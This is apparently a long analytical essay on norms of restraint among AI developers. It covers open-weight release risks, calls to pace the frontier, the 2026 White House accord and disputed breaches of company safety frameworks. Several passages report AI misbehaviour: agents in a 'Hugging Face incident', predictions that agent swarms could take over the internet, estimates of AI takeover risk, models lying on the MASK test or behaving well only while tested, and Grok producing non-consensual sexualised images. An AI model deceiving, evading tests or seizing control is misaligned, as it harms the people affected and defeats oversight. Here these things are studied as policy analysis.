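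The simplest explanation for Moonshot's caution is its commercial plans. Investors had recently valued the company at about $50 billion, and it was considering a stock market listing in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). It aimed to double its annualized revenue from the $1 billion it had passed in August. A large cyberattack that investigators traced to a Kimi model could have ruined those plans. The precaution also put little revenue at risk, because Moonshot kept the general coding skills that most customers pay for.

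The norm could still have influenced Moonshot even if the company acted out of commercial self-interest. Moonshot would gain little from announcing its restraint unless customers, investors or governments already expected developers to avoid dangerous releases. The evidence suggests that Moonshot responded to that expectation, but does not show that the company shares it. A clearer test would come if Moonshot ever had a model better at hacking than any rival's, because keeping its promise would then be expensive.

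### Whether the danger is exaggerated

Many Chinese developers follow their own norm, which favours publication. When Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk visited Chinese AI laboratories, researchers told her that openness was "in our blood". She explains in *Kimi and Xi* that they had learned a great deal from open-source software and wanted to give something back. To people with this view, the critics of GLM-5.3 are asking developers to depart from good practice.

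Lambert has defended open models on narrower grounds. When Mythos was announced, he conceded in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that cyberattacks were a more concrete worry than earlier ones about open models. But by early autumn, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of new harm. He concluded that even an open-weight Mythos would have left the world "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk.

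Lambert had second thoughts within weeks. During what some people called "Black October", researchers disclosed many critical flaws in widely used software, and reports of hacking increased. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. These disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders with closed models find flaws too, and reported flaws can be fixed. The lack of visible harm in September was no better as evidence, since a skilled intruder may stay hidden for months.

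This is mainly an application dispute. Lambert accepts that releasing a sufficiently dangerous model could be wrong but denies that present models are that dangerous. New evidence can change this kind of view, and it partly changed his. The researchers who publish on principle raise a validity dispute because they regard openness as right in itself. Semafor argues that a ban would be futile and that society should prepare for powerful open models instead. This argument fits neither category well, since a norm can be justified even if it is impossible to enforce.

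### Biological weapons and larger risks

A stronger challenge to the norm's validity comes from someone who thinks open-weight models could kill a great many people. The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. The estimate is very uncertain. It implies that open weights would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by about a third of a percentage point, but the essay gives the increase only as "somewhat more than 0.1%", which on its own would mean a little over 30,000 deaths a year.

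The essay nevertheless advises people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against these releases. Independent researchers can freely study and modify open models, which may help them make later and far more powerful systems safe. Open models also show the public what AI can do. The essay puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. The estimated pandemic deaths would total 500,000 over five years, about 0.03% of that number. On these figures, open-weight releases would prevent more deaths than they cause if they reduced the larger toll by more than about 0.03%.

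The argument's main weakness is that nobody can measure so small an effect, and open weights could just as well increase the danger by the same amount, for instance by helping more groups build advanced AI. One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which become dangerous later than large ones. If so, a developer could provide most of the research benefit without releasing its most capable model.

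*Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (Adler, 2025) makes the opposing case. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, points out that a model like DeepSeek's is free to download, cannot be made to keep its safeguards and comes from outside American jurisdiction, so careful behaviour by Anthropic would not be enough. He calls this the "adoption problem" and argues that the United States and China should negotiate limits that bind developers in both countries. He acknowledges that few people want to commit a biological attack, and that laboratory materials may be harder to obtain than instructions. Those doubts are about application, because they concern how dangerous the models are. His disagreement with the 2025 essay is about validity, because it would remain even if both sides accepted the same estimate of deaths.

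The 2026 cyber tests cannot settle either question, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities. But in May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give amateurs significant help with biological weapons. If open models are also only months behind in biology, they have probably already passed Opus 4's level.

Despite their disagreement, both sides want developers to test for these dangers and take precautions. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* calls publishing such a model a "unilateral and aggressive" act, and urges people to hold companies to promises they have already made. By that standard, people could criticize Z.ai if releasing GLM-5.3 broke the company's Seoul commitment, but could not criticize Moonshot simply for publishing Kimi K3. The essay also argues against opposing early releases to set a precedent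 for more dangerous ones, because such a campaign would lose political support for an uncertain gain. It predicts that most companies and governments will voluntarily stop publishing weights once models can greatly speed up AI research. Relying on that prediction is risky if developers come to treat years of publishing without obvious disaster as proof that the practice is safe.

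## Who promotes the norm and who opposes it

A norm entrepreneur is a person or organisation that tries to persuade others to adopt or keep to a norm. In late 2026 the most prominent norm entrepreneurs in AI were company heads and some of their employees, who recommended restraint that their own companies would have to practise. Their opponents included the US president and the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

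### How a norm takes hold

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a life cycle of norms in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Norm entrepreneurs first try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a norm. If they succeed, the norm passes a tipping point and many other states quickly adopt it, even without much pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate to other governments. Eventually officials follow the norm out of habit and stop arguing about it.

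Many norms never reach a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink thought rarely came before about a third of states had adopted the norm. The campaign against landmines reached that share in May 1997, when about 60 states supported a ban, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. But some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France made landmines, so their support mattered more than the support of a country that had none.

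After a violation, norm entrepreneurs have to say publicly that someone broke the norm, explain the harm so that people outside the field care about it, propose a clearer rule, and recruit others to condemn the breach. He Jiankui's critics did most of this within days, though China did not add the clearer rule to its criminal law until 2021.

Alan Bloomfield's *Norm Antipreneurs and Theorising Resistance to Normative Change* (2016) uses the term "antipreneurs" for people who defend the existing order against a new norm. They often have the easier task because they can win by blocking change and can insist that the other side prove change is necessary.

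Which side has that advantage in AI depends on what people see as the status quo. In Congress, opponents of restraint win if no law passes. But inside a company that has followed a safety framework for years, anyone who wants to release a dangerous model has to argue for the change. If others tolerate a violation, the burden of proof may shift to the people who want safeguards, as it did at NASA before the *Challenger* launch.

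### The September 2026 calls to slow down

The Hugging Face incident gave people promoting the norm a vivid example of harm. OpenAI had not released the agents, so the incident did not break the release norm, but it suggested that restraint might have to begin before release. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no developer had solved alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors or governments could then enforce.

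The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. On 16 September the company repeated Pachocki's judgement in its own name and published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

In between, on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. AI had begun to speed up its own development, Amodei argued, and within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the internet. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the plan:

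- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own rules.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

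Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also expressed support. Only Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take any action, and their promises did not require either company to slow down.

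Even that promise has weakened somewhat in practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the access that both companies have given but says it is less than an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, had already proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its work and notify other developers, which would pause similar work. This is the opposite of a competitor clause, because one company's caution would make the others more careful. Amodei's plan received far more attention because he ran one of the leading companies.

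### When self-interest discredits a promise

Executives who promote restraint are asking for rules that would also bind their competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic from start-ups that could not afford to comply. It also alleges that the evaluators Amodei favours are too close to the company. It says METR receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, Anthropic's president.

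This suspicion is more persuasive for some parts of the plan than others. A limit on the rate of progress could preserve Anthropic's lead. Independent evaluators with access to Anthropic's systems are more likely to embarrass it, if they really are independent.

A company's call for restraint is weak evidence of sincerity because an opportunistic company can easily make one too. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of opportunistic ones would call for a slowdown, hearing the call raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of sincere companies but only 10% of opportunistic ones would take an expensive step unilaterally, seeing that step raises the probability from 50% to 86%.

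Anthropic's delay in training its next model may be such a step. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical, noting that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule and that the company had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

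But Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay in October and a false statement there would carry legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay, though the prospectus does not show how much the delay cost.

Self-interest can also make a promise more believable. A developer that expects a rival's disaster to ruin the whole industry has a selfish reason to want everyone's models to be safe, including its own, and to report violations. A developer will also probably keep a promise that helps it recruit researchers or win cautious customers. The promise becomes doubtful when circumstances change and keeping it no longer serves the developer. Anthropic's policy, for instance, lets the company stop delaying a highly capable model once it has lost its lead, so Anthropic's support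 for restraint would be more convincing if it continued after a rival had overtaken the company.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

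- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

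The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as continued self-regulation.

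None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were at least asked to set one for themselves. A company could follow the accord and still release a dangerous model if its board committee considered the problem fixed. The layers also don't require a slower pace. The main advance is that all five developers accepted outside checks, so critics can now ask each one who its auditor is and what the auditor found.

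Trump and Huang signed without being persuaded by Amodei's view of the danger. They may have signed for the sake of reputation, which is why many states adopt norms before they believe in them, according to Finnemore and Sikkink. They may also have acted as antipreneurs, accepting a mild rule to head off a stricter one, since Trump had resisted calls for new safety regulation.

### The case against restraint

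Opponents of a slowdown think its advocates exaggerate the danger. Huang called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives", and Trump called such fears a "hoax", according to CBS News. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who formerly advised Trump on AI, accepted that some caution was warranted but said the warnings were "becoming a panic" and that companies should manage the risks themselves.

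There is some evidence for this view. OpenAI worried about GPT-2 in 2019, but researchers found little misuse of it. Amodei's prediction about the internet should be easier to judge because its deadline is September 2027, but if developers do slow down, a year without incident will prove little. Sacks's side also argues that liability for harmful products already gives companies a reason to be careful, a point that the guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* debate. Liability is a weaker deterrent when a disaster would be too large for any company to pay for.

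The best argument against delay comes from Amodei's own hopes for AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of losing a father to an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent one in 20 of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 3 million more deaths. Yet in a world of about 8 billion people, a year's delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. The disagreement about delay is therefore largely about the size of the risk, and someone who thinks the danger is a hoax will count only the lost cures.

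Opponents also fear that China would overtake the United States. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-week delay would use up almost half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. A slowdown would also be hard to verify, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering questions from the outside. The article compares this with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which banned tests in the atmosphere but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance.

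That comparison counts against limits on development more than against the release norm, because releases are public.

Chinese critics object on grounds of fairness. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". The accusation was predictable, because Amodei wants China to cooperate but also wants tighter restrictions on its access to chips. The African Union's quarrel with the International Criminal Court suggests that a complaint about fairness can grow into a rejection of the norm itself.

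Competition with China has also led some people to want a stricter slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Lifland and Trump both take Chinese competition seriously, but they differ over how dangerous the technology is and whether to try for a deal first.

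### Employees as norm entrepreneurs

Employees can promote restraint inside the companies that would have to practise it. They know more than outsiders about what the models can do, and companies compete hard to hire them. In July 2026 staff at frontier developers circulated a statement asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei also signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 signatures as of 28 July, 267 of them anonymous.

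Others resigned. In September Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic because it seemed more careful, announced a decision to leave the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Giving up a well-paid job is more convincing than signing a petition, but it also removes a critic from where decisions are made. Joe Benton left an Anthropic safety team the same week. In a post quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), Benton wrote that many safety researchers think that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

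### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said talking to METR was part of the job.

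It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. An AI company has good reasons to control sensitive information, since a leak could help someone steal a model or attack the company's systems. But evaluators depend on staff to tell them things the company might prefer not to disclose, and a manager can see a breach of confidence in a conversation that an evaluator considers cooperation.

The dismissals could discourage objections even if OpenAI's account is accurate. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communication about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who do not know exactly what the three did cannot tell which conversations could get them fired, so the easiest precaution is to say less. As in Axelrod's simulations, the people who could enforce the norm would be worse off for doing so. OpenAI could limit this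 effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators and by protecting those who follow them.

### Whether five or six companies can have a tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink put a norm's tipping point at adoption by about a third of states, in a world of nearly 200. A third of the accord's six signatory companies is two, so by that measure the release norm passed its tipping point in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks. Yet several companies have since made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In so small a group, one company's change of mind moves the share of adopters by 17 percentage points, and the last company to adopt the norm would be joining only a few competitors whose motives it knows well.

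The heads of three rival developers endorsed Amodei's plan within 48 hours, but by 30 November the two leading companies were proposing different rules. Altman and Brockman wanted developers to agree on capability thresholds, measured partly by how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei wanted a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether rivals were following comparable standards. OpenAI had less information than a state that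 joins a treaty, which at least knows who else has signed and what they have promised.

Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of critical states is more useful here than their tipping point. A slowdown requires both Anthropic and OpenAI, because other developers could not make up for either one racing ahead. The release norm requires every developer capable of publishing a dangerous open-weight model, including those in China, since a single release makes the model available to everyone. A tipping point is more plausible among these companies' thousands of employees. Each employee who objects makes it easier for the next to speak up, and a developer would struggle to release a model if enough of its staff refused to help.

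## Recording violations and making them costly to a reputation

Employees can object before a company releases a model. After the release, critics mostly have to rely on the company's concern for its reputation. For this to work, someone has to detect the violation and show that the company broke a rule it had stated. An audience the company depends on then has to care, and the company has to decide that it would rather change its conduct than put up with the criticism.

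Critics can fail at any of these steps. They usually learn of a breach from documents the company publishes, so a company that publishes nothing is hard to catch. Vague rules make a breach easy to deny. Customers may care more about how well a model writes code than about a missing safety report. Even a company that responds to criticism may rewrite the rule instead of following it.

Suppose critics detect half of all violations, prove half of those they detect, and interest an important audience in half of those they prove. Only 12.5% of violations would then cause the company any loss. In the earlier example of a penalty for a lone violator, a loss of 4.4 was enough to deter a violation when the chance of punishment was 50%. At 12.5%, the loss has to be 17.8, or almost six periods of ordinary earnings.

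### Three tallies of promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in 2024. They included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gives a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

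The abstract gives the average score as 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the version. The best figure is 53%, because the results section gives 53.3%, which matches its averages for groups of companies. (Its scores for individual companies average 52.5%, but Adobe's seems to be a misprint.) Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

Because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, a company that scored zero for protecting its weights may protect them badly or may keep its precautions secret. Some high scores also mean little. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that make neither received full marks.

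The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, graded the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments when their safety frameworks were due in February 2025. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It also considered every company's risk thresholds vague, even those of companies that had published on time. The grades are based mostly on written policies, so a company could get a good grade for a strict policy and later ignore it.

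The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written promises. Seven outside reviewers used public documents and the companies' survey answers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, which ranged from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers.

| Tally | Companies | Evidence up to | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 White House signatories | December 2024 | OpenAI, 83.3% | Apple, 13.3% |
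| The Midas Project | 16 Seoul signatories | February 2025 | Anthropic, B− | Six companies, F |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine leading developers | June 2026 | Anthropic, C+ | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

The index's most important finding for the release norm is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. The reviewers accused them of moving the goalposts and said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta had risen from D to D+. These changes may be partly due to the indicators the institute had added on safety incidents and military use.

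Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises open weights even though businesses that use its models can add their own safety controls, but this objection doesn't address users who want no controls.

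All three tallies depend heavily on what companies disclose. They can show that a company failed to publish something it had promised, but they seldom show whether it released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Individual releases are better evidence of that.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, a document that describes how a company built and tested a model. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for major new models (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). It had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at the Seoul AI summit.

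Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June. One AI governance expert called the short card "meager". In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google answered that it was keeping its commitments.

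Critics did get some information. In April Google had not answered questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, but in August it said the institute had. The lawmakers wanted more, and asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, so that a company could not postpone the report by calling a release a preview.

Other developers were also falling short around this time. OpenAI published the report on its Deep Research product weeks late, and researchers criticised Meta's report on Llama 4 as too thin. OpenAI then declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". These lapses look like the spread of violations that Granovetter's model predicts, but the companies may have been responding separately to the same pressures. Competition was intense, and the new US administration had just told an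 AI summit in Paris that growth should come before safety.

For three weeks, anyone could use Google's model, but outsiders had no way to check whether its safeguards were adequate. The report's lateness does not show that they were inadequate.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The accompanying report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, says this was the first launch the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity, though OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model, as its *Cyber Safety* describes.

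The dispute concerned other safeguards that OpenAI's framework also called for, against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the rule did not look ambiguous.

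This dispute is about how the rule applies, since OpenAI never denied that a dangerous model needs safeguards. It depends partly on what the company had meant, which outsiders cannot observe. OpenAI first explained its reading in the report it published with the model, so developers and customers who had relied on the framework had no earlier warning. It is suspicious to discover that a rule was badly written just when it becomes burdensome, although anyone who follows a rule can make that discovery.

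The judgement about autonomy is also hard to trust because the opposite conclusion would have meant more work for OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described the same problem there. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Gallagher works with The Midas Project, so her article is partly the accuser's own account.

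The criticism does not seem to have changed the rule. In September 2026 OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework, so its clarification was still only in a report on one model. By then the company also faced a similar allegation over Astra.

### The Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google called it "a major upgrade" in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

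Google published results for the update, but its *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and physics. When The Midas Project asked about risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google had corrected its initial statement and did not think the improvement technically triggered its framework's requirements.

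A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on this model, and that people had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because a company can greatly improve a reasoning mode without replacing the underlying model, for example by letting the model try more solutions before it answers.

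Google published a model card with its next major release, which it had failed to do for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier. It may have improved, or it may have learned only to publish on time for anything it calls a new model, while exempting large improvements that it calls updates.

Google attracted less criticism than OpenAI, though it had disclosed less. Calvin complained that companies that "do nothing get a free pass" while those that disclose risks face scrutiny. If critics keep punishing only the violations companies disclose, a developer that cares about its reputation has a reason to disclose less.

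### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety testing, as Fortune (2025) reported. The following month it published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and a safety framework that was six months late. The framework contained something unusual, a numerical limit that a model had to meet before deployment. Its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 50%.

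MASK compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers when it is asked neutrally. In one example, the tester casts the model as a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the same question without the role. If the two answers contradict each other, the model has lied.

About a week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives its dishonesty rate as 71.9%. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, and because the model knew less than Grok 4 about subjects such as biological weapons. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that the framework made no exception for either reason.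 Gallagher adds that losing control may be a greater danger with coding models, since they act on computer systems instead of only answering questions.

This is the clearest of the four breaches, because xAI published both the limit and the result, but it reveals the least about danger. According to the essay, a model's tendency to lie when instructed has almost nothing to do with whether it secretly pursues its own goals, and a model could recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. A precise rule makes violations easy to prove even when the rule covers something unimportant.

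AI Lab Watch reported that xAI had not replied a week after the essay first appeared. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from the end of December, kept the 50% limit and still made no exception for coding models. The scores of xAI's other models varied.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% |
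| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in the company's catalogue of models for business customers. That model also exceeded the limit with its reasoning mode off. The fall to 27% is the best sign of improvement, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) used a modified version of the test and says the change may have come from the model following instructions better. It does not mention the earlier breach, so criticism may have had nothing to do with the fall.

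### Who imposed costs

No company is known to have lost a major customer, a prominent employee or an investor over any of these four disputes. The critics were mostly watchdogs, journalists and academics. Their arguments were often good, but the companies didn't need their cooperation to stay in business.

Business customers could demand a model card before they sign a contract. But a missing card does not make a product work worse, and a customer who refuses a better model bears the disadvantage alone. This pressure can be weak, as when Microsoft's catalogue offered Grok 4 Fast on the same page that listed the model's dishonesty rates.

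Staff are a more promising audience, because they understand the technical issues and are expensive to replace. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. His claim gets some support from the latest survey, which five of the nine companies answered, when hardly any had wanted to take part at first. But filling in a survey takes little effort, and four of those five had weakened their pledges to pause.

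Investors may reward a violation if it brings a product to market sooner. They would have reason to object if they expected it to lead to lawsuits, lost contracts or a ban, so their pressure on a company depends largely on pressure from plaintiffs, customers and regulators.

Governments had the most power over these companies but used little of it. The 60 British lawmakers could embarrass Google but not penalise it. California's attorney general could have sued OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the office would not say whether it was investigating. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows that companies respond much faster when a government acts.

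### Grok's sexualised images

Public pressure on an AI company was much stronger in January 2026, after users of the social network X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. They posted the results publicly, often in reply to the person in the picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

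On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tool on its platform to paying subscribers, which critics said was selling the abuse instead of stopping it. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened an investigation later that month.

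Within about two weeks, critics had forced a change, which a year of complaints about model cards had not done. In February, however, Reuters reported that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even when reporters told it that the subjects had not consented. Indonesia and Malaysia did get X to promise further safeguards before they lifted their bans.

Commercial partners did much less. xAI announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, though investors had probably made their decisions before the scandal grew. On 12 January the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Pentagon would start using Grok. Apple and Google kept X and Grok in their app stores after three US senators asked them to remove both. There was no effective metanorm, in Axelrod's terms, because these companies and officials faced few consequences for continuing to deal with the violator.

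Generating sexualised images is not a dangerous capability under safety frameworks, but the case resembled the four disputed releases in that xAI had offered a powerful tool without adequate safeguards. The main difference was that people could see who had suffered.

A woman who finds an altered picture of herself online can complain to a regulator, speak to a journalist or sue. The picture proves what happened, so nobody needs a company's internal test results. Many countries already had laws against such images. By contrast, when a company releases a model with weak protection against biological weapons, there may be no victims for years and then possibly a great many, and nobody can say in advance who they will be.

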